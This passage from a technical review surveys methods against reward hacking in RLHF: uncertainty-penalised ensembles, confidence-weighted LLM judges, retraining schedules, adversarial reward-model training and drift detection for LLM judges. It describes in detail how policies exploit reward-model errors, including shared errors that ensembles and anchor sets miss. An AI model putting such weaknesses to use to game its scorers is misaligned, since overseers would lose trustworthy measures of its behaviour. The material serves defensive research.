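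The paper's abstract reports less reward hacking and better alignment, but its experiments only test predictions on fixed data sets. On the least uncertain half of the test responses, the method explained 54% of the variance in HelpSteer ratings, compared with 53% for the best alternatives and 40% for an ensemble. On the other two data sets, it beat the best alternative by two to three points. These results suggest that the intervals help find reliable scores, but they don't show how a policy trained with the corrected advantages would behave.

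### Discounting by disagreement among value models

Uncertainty can also lower the predicted future reward of an action. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, does this with an ensemble of five value models. The agent ranks actions by

J = μ/(1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

Here μ is the ensemble's mean prediction, σₘ is the standard deviation of its predictions, and σₕ is the standard deviation of rewards from several annotators. The weights α and β are both 0.5 in the experiments. With λ = 2 and all annotators in agreement, an action with a predicted value of 4 keeps that value if σₘ is 0 but drops to 2 if σₘ is 1.

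Singha tested the method on small grids where an agent is meant to reach a goal worth 10 points but can collect 4 points at a trap that the true objective penalises. The table shows the average number of trap visits late in training on the smallest grid.

| Method | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary value learning | 16.2 |
| Measures both kinds of disagreement but doesn't discount | 13.5 |
| Discounts by annotator disagreement only | 9 |
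| Discounts by value-model disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounts by both | 0 |

Measuring disagreement had little effect until the agent acted on it. Acting on value-model disagreement alone cut visits to trap states by about three-quarters. The last improvement, from annotator disagreement, is less informative because the annotators were simulated. One of the three annotators gave erratic rewards specifically in trap states, so their disagreement marked the traps by design.

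The agent that discounted by both avoided the trap but still did the task poorly. Its average true return was −4.0, better than the ordinary agent's −19.8 but far below the reward for reaching the goal. Singha also tested the method on simulated walking robots, but not on language models.

Dividing by the uncertainty works only for positive values. If an action has a predicted value of −4, disagreement between the value models would raise it to −2, making a bad action look better. Singha proves that the discount behaves well when the predicted value, μ, is not negative. Rewards for language models are often centred near zero, so a developer would have to shift them first, and the size of the shift would affect which actions the agent prefers. Subtracting a penalty avoids this problem because adding a constant to every value doesn't change the ranking.

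### Training against two judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) compared several rules in training runs with language-model judges. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on medical questions, with judges that rated each response against a rubric. They then tested the trained models on 3,931 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The model scored 0.257 before training. After training with a single judge, it scored between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on which of five judges was used.

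Their method, RaRE, combines two ideas, the first of which is confidence weighting. Each judge's probabilities for the grades from 1 to 5 give an average grade and a variance, and the judge's weight is 1/(1 + variance). If one judge is certain of a 4 and another splits its probability evenly between 1 and 3, their average grades are 4 and 2 and their weights are 1 and 0.5. The combined grade is then 3.33, compared with an unweighted average of 3. Unlike verdict entropy, this weight depends on how far apart the grades are.

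The second idea is to drop contested responses. If the judges' ratings of a response differ by more than 30% of the scale, the program replaces its reward with the average reward of the uncontested responses in its group. The response then has an advantage of zero, so it doesn't affect the update. A penalty would instead teach the policy to avoid contested responses.

| Judges | Mean | Mean with dropping | Confidence-weighted | Confidence-weighted with dropping |
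|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.307 | 0.347 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | – | 0.295 | 0.330 | 0.364 |

Using Gemini as the only judge led to a score of 0.296, compared with 0.338 for DeepSeek and 0.339 for GPT-4o-mini. Plain averaging of Gemini and DeepSeek did worse than DeepSeek alone. Dropping the roughly 5% of responses the two judges disagreed on most raised the score to 0.347, slightly above the best single judge. The same method scored 0.295 with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, well below either judge alone, so dropping contested responses doesn't reliably make averaging work.

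The results also change erratically with the threshold for dropping contested responses. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the first pair scored 0.314 with no responses dropped, 0.273 with about 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5% and 0.251 with 14%. The untrained model scored 0.266 on this subset. Dropping 2% of responses is unlikely to undo most of the benefit of training if dropping 5% increases it, so the differences probably come from scores varying by several points between training runs. The published confidence intervals for HealthBench don't include that variation, because they come from resampling the test prompts.

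The comparison of confidence weights has the same problem. When Liu and colleagues instead weighted each judge by the probability of its most likely grade, the score fell from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's score. The two weights are often similar, and in the example above they are identical, at 1 and 0.5.

GPT-4o-mini graded the final test and was also a training judge in the second pair, so its grades could favour models trained on its scores. Liu and colleagues checked for this by regrading the responses with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family.

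| Training method | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted with dropping | 0.364 | 0.355 |
| DeepSeek alone | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| Mean with dropping (Gemini and DeepSeek) | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 | 0.308 |

The combination of both ideas stayed ahead under the independent grader. The mean with dropping scored below DeepSeek alone, so its small lead over single judges depended on the grader. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant across five training runs.

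Much of the disagreement may have come from one judge being more lenient than the other. In other runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the program dropped 25% of the responses, and GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of the dropped responses higher than the DeepSeek model had. Putting both judges' scores on a common scale first would probably have removed many of these disagreements.

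In other cases the stricter judge was right. One rubric required the answer to state that doctors should not override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. GPT-4o-mini gave 4.99 to a response that concluded overriding the refusal could be justified, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96. Dropping the response discarded DeepSeek's correct low score, whereas taking the minimum of the two scores would have kept it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can discard responses in which only one judge detected a safety problem.

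### How much the choice of rule matters

In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab also used their experiment with five reward models to compare six rules for selecting one of 32 candidate answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Four of the rules were the mean, the minimum, a penalised mean and the best single reward model.

The other two rules, covariance weighting and CARE, were more elaborate. Covariance weighting gives more weight to scorers whose errors are small and unlike the others'. For two scorers with independent errors of variance 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which give a combined error variance of 0.8, compared with 1.25 for the plain mean. Estimating these variances requires examples of known quality. CARE is designed to estimate and remove hidden influences that affect several judges at once.

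| Rule | Correct answers selected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, penalised mean, covariance weighting | 13 each | 10.8% |
| Mean | 12 | 10.0% |
| CARE | 11 | 9.2% |
| Best single reward model | 9 | 7.5% |

The top three rules beat the mean by one problem out of 120, and no rule differed from the mean by more than chance could explain. At least one candidate was correct on 44 of the problems, so all the rules left a lot of room for improvement. The rules differed more in how much they overrated the answers they selected. The best single model overrated its selections clearly more than the mean did, and covariance weighting was the only rule that overrated them no more than the mean.

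This comparison doesn't rule out that caution helps in harder conditions. It used one task and a weak generator, and choosing among 32 candidates puts little optimization pressure on the scorers. In an experiment with up to 12,500 candidates, Coste and colleagues saw the mean fail only when the labels were noisy. A policy in training can also learn to produce outputs that a rule handles badly, and testing on a fixed set of candidates can't reveal this. RaRE did involve training, but most of its differences between rules are no larger than the apparent variation between its runs.

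The evidence supports the plain mean of several diverse scorers, on a common scale, as a reasonable default. A developer with noisy labels or a long training run has the most reason to try the minimum or a penalty. To test whether either helps, the developer would need several runs per rule and a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, because the mean, the minimum and the penalties all leave the scorers' shared errors in place.

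## When should a reward model be retrained, and on which data?

New labels can correct even errors that all the scorers share. Once a policy has moved to responses that its reward model rates wrongly, the developer can collect labels on some of those responses and retrain the reward model. The loop has four steps:

1. Sample responses from the current policy.
2. Collect preference labels on pairs of these responses.
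3. Retrain the reward model with the new labels.
4. Resume training the policy against the new reward model, and repeat.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using comparisons between clips of one or two seconds. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, at a rate that halved each time the number of training steps doubled. When they instead collected them all at the start, the reward model got no labels on the agents' later behaviour. Some agents then learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, so the rallies went on and on.

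### A fixed schedule or a trigger

Later systems have mostly kept to fixed schedules. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared several schedules in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy. Their offline method labels only the initial policy's responses and trains the reward model once. The periodic method collects 25,600 labels at a time, then retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the labels so far. The online method updates both models after every 64 labels. With the same number of labels, the periodic and online methods did much better than the offline one. Shorter periods improve the periodic method further, but each period requires another full retraining, which the online method avoids.

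Retraining doesn't always require new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model after a set number of policy updates by reweighting the original comparisons. Each comparison gets the weight

w = π(y⁺|x)π(y⁻|x) / (π₀(y⁺|x)π₀(y⁻|x))

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the initial one, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the chosen and rejected responses. Comparisons between responses that the current policy would still write therefore count for more. This beat standard PPO and DPO on a summarisation task and a chatbot task.

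The weights can become extreme. If the current policy makes every token in two 100-token responses 5% more likely, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and a few such comparisons can dominate the training. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 reduces the problem but adds some bias. A power of 0.1 reduces this weight to about 2.7. Weighting can't train the reward model to recognize a trick that appears nowhere in the original data.

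None of these methods uses a warning signal to decide when to retrain. A trigger based on disagreement would retrain the reward model whenever the ensemble's average disagreement on current responses passed a threshold. No published study seems to have compared such a trigger with a fixed schedule for reward models. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) sets up a similar comparison for ordinary classifiers. Its options are no retraining, a fixed interval, a threshold rule and a learned rule that weighs improvement against cost. The true outcomes of those classifiers' predictions eventually become available, but someone has to label a reward model's outputs to find its errors.

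Disagreement alone may not be a good trigger for retraining. When Formenti and colleagues trained policies to provoke disagreement, average disagreement more than doubled while the ensemble's error rate fell, so the trigger would have gone off as the scores became more accurate. It would also miss errors that the ensemble's members share, and the developer would have to reset its threshold after every retraining.

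A reasonable compromise is to retrain on a fixed schedule, but to label a small sample early if disagreement rises and retrain early if the labels confirm that accuracy has fallen. With 200 labelled comparisons, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 75% to 65%.

### What to keep from earlier rounds

After several rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer has multiple data sets, reward models and policies, and must decide which to reuse. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the options over four rounds, each of which added labels for 1,000 prompts. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer, a 410-million-parameter policy, and reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters. These models are very small, so the ranking of the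 options is more informative than the size of the differences.

One study compared training the reward model on the newest labels only, on all labels so far, and on a sample of all labels no larger than one round's worth. Using all the labels worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200 nats. Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's policy had a negative gold score, while the fourth round's stayed positive with all three options.

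The improvement came both from labelling the latest policy's responses and from having more labels. A reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 labels did better than the first-round model, even though it had no more data. Training on the full set worked better than training on the fixed-size sample, which did only slightly better than the newest labels alone. The advantage of keeping all the labels may shrink with larger data sets, because 1,000 comparisons are very little data for a reward model.

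Restarting the policy from the initial model in every round was the most robust choice. Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly because the new reward model could not undo earlier overoptimisation. The average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round, which Wolf and colleagues attribute to falling policy entropy. They also tried starting partway between the previous round's starting weights and its final weights. Results then improved from round to round, but runs that had overoptimised badly didn't recover. However, a restarted policy can't build on what it learned in earlier rounds.

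With the smaller reward models, an ensemble of the models from successive rounds added little, and its mean score worked no better than the newest model alone. This may be because the older models keep their errors. If three of them overrate a trick by 4 points and the newest doesn't overrate it, the mean of all four still overrates it by 3. With the larger reward models, both the mean and the minimum score improved considerably, and by the fourth round they came close to the results of one model trained on all the labels.

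Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every combination of choices.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Even when a reward model is retrained on a fixed schedule, disagreement can help decide which responses to label. Christiano and colleagues had three reward models predict the preferred clip in ten times as many pairs as they planned to label, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions had the highest variance. According to Gleave and Irving, this improved results on around three-quarters of the tasks, but random pairs worked better on some.

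Gleave and Irving (2022) tried a similar rule on language models, and it did no better than random choice. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) also found little benefit from choosing pairs by uncertainty alone, but a related rule worked. In their system, 30 open-weight models each answer a prompt. An ensemble of heads on a frozen backbone estimates a score and an uncertainty for every answer, and a selection rule picks two. A language-model judge labels the pair, and the system updates the ensemble before the next batch of prompts.

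Let d be the difference between two answers' estimated scores and u the sum of their uncertainties. Two of the rules are:

- InfoMax picks the pair with the largest σ(d + u) − σ(d − u), which is the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest σ(d + u), which is the pair in which one answer might be better by the widest margin.

Suppose one pair has d = 0 and u = 1, and another has d = 3 and u = 0.5. InfoMax scores them 0.46 and 0.05 and selects the first, while DeltaUCB scores them 0.73 and 0.97 and selects the second.

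A third rule, DRTS, draws random scores from the ensemble's plausible range and pairs the answer that scores highest in one draw with the answer that scores lowest in another. The table shows how much each rule improved a policy trained with DPO on the selected pairs (averaged over four benchmarks) and a reward model trained on the same pairs (tested on RewardBench 2).

| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Policy's gain | Reward model's gain |
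|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Judge's best and worst answers | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, InfoMax was no better than random choice for reward models and clearly worse for policies. DRTS and DeltaUCB did better on both, probably because pairs with a wide quality gap give a clearer training signal.

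It is less clear how much the uncertainty estimates contributed. Pairing the answers the judge rated best and worst did almost as well without them. None of the nine rules in the full comparison chooses pairs only by the widest gap in estimated scores, so the comparison does not isolate the contribution of uncertainty.

Active selection also saved fewer labels for reward models than for policies. With the two new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained a better policy than 60,000 random pairs did. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full set without active selection.

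Choosing data by disagreement alone worked for Asghari and colleagues. In their best method, the current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, 100 heads predict which response in each pair would win, and the pair with the highest variance between predictions is sent for labeling. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched offline training with 200,000. Both online updating and the choice of pairs contributed to that tenfold reduction, and the paper's thousandfold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation. A Gemini-based reward model replaced human annotators and also graded the final policies, so the experiment couldn't reveal errors in the labels.

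| Study | Candidates for labelling | Ensemble | Choosing by disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | clips from the current agent | three separate networks | helped on most tasks |
| Gleave and Irving | existing pairs of summaries | fine-tuned copies of one language model | no gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues | responses from 30 other models | heads on a frozen backbone | no gain |
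| Asghari and colleagues | responses from the current policy | heads on a backbone that keeps training | helped |

The source of the candidate responses may explain much of this pattern. Responses sampled from one policy are often nearly identical, so labeling a random pair can add little information. In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the heads disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral." Thirty different models seldom give such similar answers, so even a random pair is informative. Gleave and Irving's method also could only choose among ready-made pairs, which they thought might have hidden some of its benefit.

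Ensemble diversity is a less convincing explanation, because Asghari and colleagues' heads share a backbone, while Gleave and Irving fine-tuned every member in full. However, Asghari and colleagues also used random networks to keep the heads from converging.

### Retraining on responses that fool the reward model

Adv-RM uses disagreement between reward models to create training data. Bukharin and colleagues use an adversarial policy to find responses that one reward model rates highly and a second rates very low. They make each of these the rejected response in a new preference pair, and the chosen response is an ordinary one that the first model rated above average. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the adversarial policy no longer found successful attacks.

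Policies could train against the new reward model for about three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared, or two to three times as many in the tests with real preference data. Their best performance improved only slightly, so the main benefit is more time for the developer to stop the run. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses are too similar. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

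No person checks the new pairs, so the method depends on the second model's low scores being right. Those scores were usually right in the attacks that human annotators checked, but when they are wrong, the new pairs can teach the reward model to reject good responses.

The search avoids errors that both reward models share, because it maximises the first model's score minus about ten times the second's. If the first model gives a bad response a 3, the response is worth 3 + 30 = 33 when the second model gives it −3, but 3 − 30 = −27 when the second model also gives it 3. The new training data therefore omits shared errors, and a policy trained on the new reward model can still exploit them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss responses that all the reward models overrate.

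Labelling a random sample of the current policy's responses also covers shared errors. If 5% of responses exploit a flaw, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one. Very common flaws are harder to detect through comparisons, because a comparison reveals a flaw only if just one of the two responses has it. If 95% of responses have the flaw, only about 10% of random pairs will show this contrast. Pairing the current policy's responses with those of an earlier policy would restore the contrast. Annotators also have to recognise the flaw, which a developer can check only by comparing their labels with more careful ones, such as those in a fixed human-labelled test set.

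### When the policy shapes its scorer's training data

When a reward model is retrained on the policy's own responses, the policy influences what the reward model learns next. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this loop as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy is the leader and moves first, and the reward model is the follower and responds by retraining.

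Standard methods such as PPO treat the reward model as fixed during each round. A policy that took retraining into account would instead maximise

r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩

Here I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's weights if response y counted slightly more in its training data, and g is the direction of weight change that would most increase the policy's average score. Their inner product measures how much training on this response would raise or lower the policy's future scores. If the reward model overrates a response, an accurate label will usually lower its score, so a policy that took future scores into account would have less incentive to produce it.

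Standard training leaves out the second term. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the policy then exploits the reward model's errors, and that retraining on the resulting data can reinforce those errors. They call this alignment collapse.

Accurate labels should correct an error once the policy exploits it, so something else must contribute to collapse. In their small-scale experiments, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and using a larger one substantially improved standard retraining. A small reward model may be able to correct its scores for one kind of response only by distorting its scores for another, which the policy can then exploit. If collapse depends on the reward model's size, retraining doesn't have to end in collapse, which would also explain why Wolf and colleagues saw overoptimisation shrink over successive rounds.

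The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), restores the missing term in a simplified form. Computing I exactly requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the reward model. FPO instead considers only how training on a response would change that response's own score. If the loss is half the squared difference between the score r and the true quality U, one training step with learning rate η changes the score by about

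−η(r − U)‖∇r‖²

where ‖∇r‖² measures how sensitive the score is to the weights. FPO drops η and adds γ times the rest to the reward. Suppose a response scores 5, its true quality is 2, ‖∇r‖² is 4 and γ is 0.1. The correction is −0.1 × 3 × 4 = −1.2, so the policy receives 3.8. An underrated response receives a bonus instead.

The simplification also removes a questionable incentive. The exact term can favour a response because training on it would raise the scores of the policy's other outputs, even if the higher scores are unwarranted. The simplified term depends only on whether the response itself is overrated or underrated.

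Since true quality is unknown in practice, a second variant of FPO estimates the correction from the last two versions of the reward model. If the latest retraining lowered a response's score from 5 to 4, the correction is −1 before multiplying by γ.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. An unmodified Llama model of the same size supplied the preference labels. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight responses to a prompt and learned from the one with the highest corrected score. A separate judge, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared how the trained policies answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

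| Comparison with standard retraining | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with access to the labeller's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO with the estimated correction | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first version used the labeller's preferences to choose among the eight responses. The standard method didn't have that information, so it may explain part of the first version's lead. The second version is the fairer comparison, and its lead is small. The one-sided p-value is 0.03, but a two-sided test would put it just above the usual 5% threshold, and neither test accounts for variation between training runs.

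In the experiment, Gauthier and colleagues also retrained only the output layer of a small reward model, the kind of limited scorer for which they expect collapse. They compared FPO with standard retraining of that layer but not with retraining the whole model, which might have prevented much of the problem without a penalty.

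## How can judge drift be detected, and when should a scorer be retired?

If a chatbot's average score falls from 0.80 to 0.72, the chatbot may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter. Similarly, if two scorers that used to agree start to disagree, one of them may have changed, or the policy may have moved to responses that they rate differently. Yang and colleagues point out that accuracy figures alone aren't enough to determine why results changed after a switch of judges. Providers can change a hosted judge without notice, so the practical way to find the cause is to score the same outputs again.

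### Rescoring a fixed set of items

*Who Drifted*, published in June 2026, describes a method that does this:

1. Before monitoring starts, set aside a collection of items that people have scored. This is the anchor set, and neither the items nor the human scores ever change.
2. Have the judge score every anchor item, and record the average gap between its scores and the human ones.
3. During monitoring, after every few ordinary items, draw one anchor item at random and have the current judge score it again.
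4. Test continuously whether the gap has moved away from its recorded average.

A decline in the chatbot can't affect the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on the anchor set, because the set contains none of the chatbot's new outputs. A lasting shift in the gap must come from the judge, its prompt or the software around it. Comparing the judge's scores with its own earlier ones would reveal the same shift, because the human scores don't change. The human scores are needed only to tell whether the judge has moved closer to people's ratings or further away.

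Continuous checking requires a special test, because an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate has another chance of a false alarm each time it is repeated. When *Who Drifted* repeated an ordinary test after every rescoring, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams without a change on one data set and 67% on another.

The replacement works like a series of bets. Let g be the gap for one rescored item, put on a scale from 0 to 1, and let g₀ be the recorded average. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each rescoring by

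1 + λ(g₀ − g)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen only from earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, g averages g₀, so the factor averages 1 and betting brings no expected gain. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, states that the wealth then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the developer looks. If the judge has become stricter, g tends to fall below g₀ and the wealth grows. A matching bet with the sign reversed detects a more lenient judge. With five grading criteria and two directions there are ten bets, so an alarm threshold of 100 limits the total false-alarm rate to 10%.

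Suppose g₀ is 0.5, λ is 1, and the judge starts scoring everything 0.2 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The rescaled gap falls by half that amount, to 0.4. If every rescoring gave exactly 0.4, the wealth would grow by 10% each time and reach 100 after 49 rescorings. Real gaps vary from item to item, which slows the growth.

*Who Drifted* tested the method on streams of 1,200 items in which the judge changed after item 300, with 60 runs per condition. The anchor set had 200 items, and the judge rescored one anchor item for every five ordinary items. The table shows how often the test detected each change and the median delay, measured in ordinary items.

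| Change to the judge | HelpSteer2 (chat responses) | TL;DR (summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97%, after 498 | 83%, after 555 |
| Stricter grading prompt | 97%, after 370 | 100%, after 205 |
| Simulated drop of 0.25 | 97%, after 120 | 100%, after 140 |

The false-alarm rate was about 3%, under the 10% limit. The switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash was hard to detect because it changed the average score on each criterion by at most 0.07. With only 50 anchor items and one rescoring for every 20 ordinary items, the test detected it in 7% of runs.

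A second test monitors the scores of ordinary outputs. If the anchor alarm goes off before this system alarm or within a fixed number of items after it, the method attributes the change to the judge, and otherwise to the system. The anchor set has to be large enough for its alarm to go off in time. On HelpSteer2, the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated judge changes to the system with the smaller set, and none with the larger set. When the grading prompt became stricter, extending the wait from 50 to 300 items cut wrong attributions from 29 to 10 in 120 runs, but a longer wait also delays the response to a real fault in the system. If both the judge and the system have changed, the method reports only the judge change.

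The guarantee assumes that the recorded average is exact. If the judge gives the same item different scores on different calls, that average contains some random error, and a test that runs long enough could eventually flag the error as drift. Scoring each anchor item several times at the start would reduce this error.

A simpler comparison is enough when the developer knows the date of an update. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared old and new versions' scores for the same essays. With 20 essays, a standard paired test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four updates. Detecting a fifth, which shifted scores by only 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays. The developer has to save the old scores in advance, because the provider may withdraw the old judge, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 during this study.

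### What an anchor set can miss

A judge can change a great deal while its average hardly moves. When Zhang and Yang replaced Gemma 3 with Gemma 4, the new version was stricter on weak research proposals by 0.80 standard deviations, but more lenient on average ones by 0.20 and on strong ones by 0.43. Overall it was only 0.11 stricter. They therefore propose three checks on about 200 judge calls, in this order:

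1. If more than half of the scores have the same value, or the judge barely separates sound items from flawed ones, don't use the new version.
2. If the new version reorders items more than one version does when it scores them twice, rescore everything with the new version or keep the old one.
3. If only the general level of the scores has moved, and more than 10% of items cross the selection threshold, adjust the scores to the old scale.

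Zhang and Yang set these limits after seeing much of their data, then applied them to two later replacements. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the checks indicated an adjustment, which reduced the share of items that crossed the threshold from 33% to 19% on a larger sample. But on their full set of proposals, all three original replacements reordered items more than repeated scoring did, so the second check, applied strictly, would have ruled out a simple adjustment for all three, including the Qwen update that Zhang and Yang treat as mainly a change of level.

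Adjusting the level of a judge's scores also leaves most of its error in place. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove a false decline of 133 points between two versions. But across all the judges, the same kind of adjustment reduced the typical error only from 191 to 160 points.

A more basic limit is that the anchor items stay the same while the policy's outputs change. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a judge's error rates can depend on what it scores, so they don't generally carry over from one agent to another. During training, a policy may find responses that an unchanged judge overrates, and rescoring the anchor set would then show no drift. Detecting this overoptimisation requires labels on the policy's current outputs, though a fixed set can still detect changes in the judge itself.

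### A judge in production

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix collects such labels. A language model writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a title, and judges check each one against three pass-or-fail criteria. In a five-week test on the mobile app, the judges assessed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. The system sent rejected explanations back for revision and dropped those that still failed after three retries.

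Each week, people labelled about 300 explanations, with fixed proportions of those that passed at once, those that passed after revision and those that the system dropped. The sample favoured newer titles, where drift was most likely. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority verdict served as the correct label.

The team compared the judges with the individual raters on three measures: the share of bad explanations rejected, the share of good ones accepted, and how often a bad explanation was rejected for the right reason. A judge would trigger an alarm if it fell more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure, either in the whole sample or among new titles.

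This limit allows for difficult samples, on which people also disagree, but an unreliable rater loosens it too. If three raters catch 95%, 90% and 85% of bad explanations, their average is 90%, the standard deviation is 5 points and the limit is 80%. If the third rater catches only 70%, the limit drops to about 59%.

The alarm never went off, so the test didn't show whether it would detect real drift. The weekly review was useful for a different reason, because reviewers kept noticing problems that the agreement figures didn't reveal:

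- Some explanations were acceptable or not depending on how confidently they were phrased.
- Some comparisons of stand-up specials relied on shared tags although the cultural contexts were very different.
- Some explanations met every criterion but were still confusing.

When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines and retune the judges. Agreement figures are a poor way to find these problems because raters and judges follow the same guidelines. If the guidelines don't cover confusing wording, both will pass a confusing explanation and agree with each other.

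Fresh labels are expensive, and a judge can replace only some of them. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites a 2025 result on using a small labelled sample to correct a judge's estimates. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this method saves at most half of the labels.

### One anchor or two

Human labels contain errors too, and these can look like errors that all the scorers share. Suppose a response's true quality is 5 and four scorers all give it 5, but the human label is 3. Compared with the label, all four scorers seem to overrate the response by 2.

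Over many responses, errors in the labels make the scorers look less independent than they are. Suppose scorers 1 and 2 have errors e₁ and e₂ and the label has error a, all independent with a variance of 1. Subtracting the label from the scores gives estimated errors of e₁ − a and e₂ − a. Each has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1 because both include a. The estimated correlation is therefore 0.5, although the true one is 0, and four independent scorers would appear equivalent to only 1.6 independent scorers. Drift detection doesn't have this problem, because the label errors are the same before and after the change.

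Using a second anchor, with error b, for scorer 2 avoids this, because the estimated errors are then e₁ − a and e₂ − b. If the anchors' errors are independent of the scorers' errors,

Cov(e₁ − a, e₂ − b) = Cov(e₁, e₂) + Cov(a, b)

The last term is zero if the two anchors' errors are also independent of each other. If those errors have a correlation of 0.6, a false covariance of 0.6 remains. A developer who has two people label each item should therefore keep both labels instead of averaging them, because averaging halves the noise but makes the remaining noise look like a shared error.

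Independence is hard to achieve. Two people with the same guidelines can make the same mistake, as the Netflix case suggests. A language model used as an anchor may share errors with the scorers. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates against true answers for each pair of judge and model. Afrin and Shihab consider two anchors most credible when they work differently, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

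Exact checkers can change too. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports regrading 800 stored runs of customer-service agents with newer grading code. The verdict changed in 77 runs, in both directions, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. In another case, the regrading program failed to load some of the tools the runs had used. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program still printed a result. A developer who uses a checker as an anchor therefore has to record its version and rerun it on stored examples after every update.

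### Four cases

Suppose a developer trains a policy on the mean score from four scorers. Every week, people compare 200 random pairs of the policy's current responses. The anchor result is good if the response people prefer has the higher mean score in at least 75% of pairs. Disagreement among the scorers is high if it exceeds a limit set using the initial policy's responses. Both limits are illustrative.

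| Disagreement | Anchor result | Action | Backed by evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Good, 82% | Trust the score | Agreement makes a verdict more likely to be right | How often to check again |
| High | Good, 79% | Blend the scores | Independent errors largely cancel in the mean | Whether to change the weights |
| High | Bad, 66% | Retire the faulty scorer | Labels can show which scorer is wrong | How poor a scorer must be |
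| Low | Bad, 64% | Retrain all four | New labels can correct shared errors | When to give up and retire them |

When the scorers agree and the labels support them, training can continue. The weekly labels are still necessary because only they can catch errors that all four scorers share. In Kohli's panel, all nine judges were wrong on about 5% of the items. Labels can still miss rare errors, since a flaw that affects 1% of pairs has a 13% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200.

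If disagreement is high but the anchor result is good, the scorers are probably making different mistakes that cancel out. The plain mean is a reasonable default in this case, since more complex rules have not clearly beaten it. Retraining because of disagreement alone could waste labels, since disagreement rose while the error rate fell in experiments by Formenti and colleagues.

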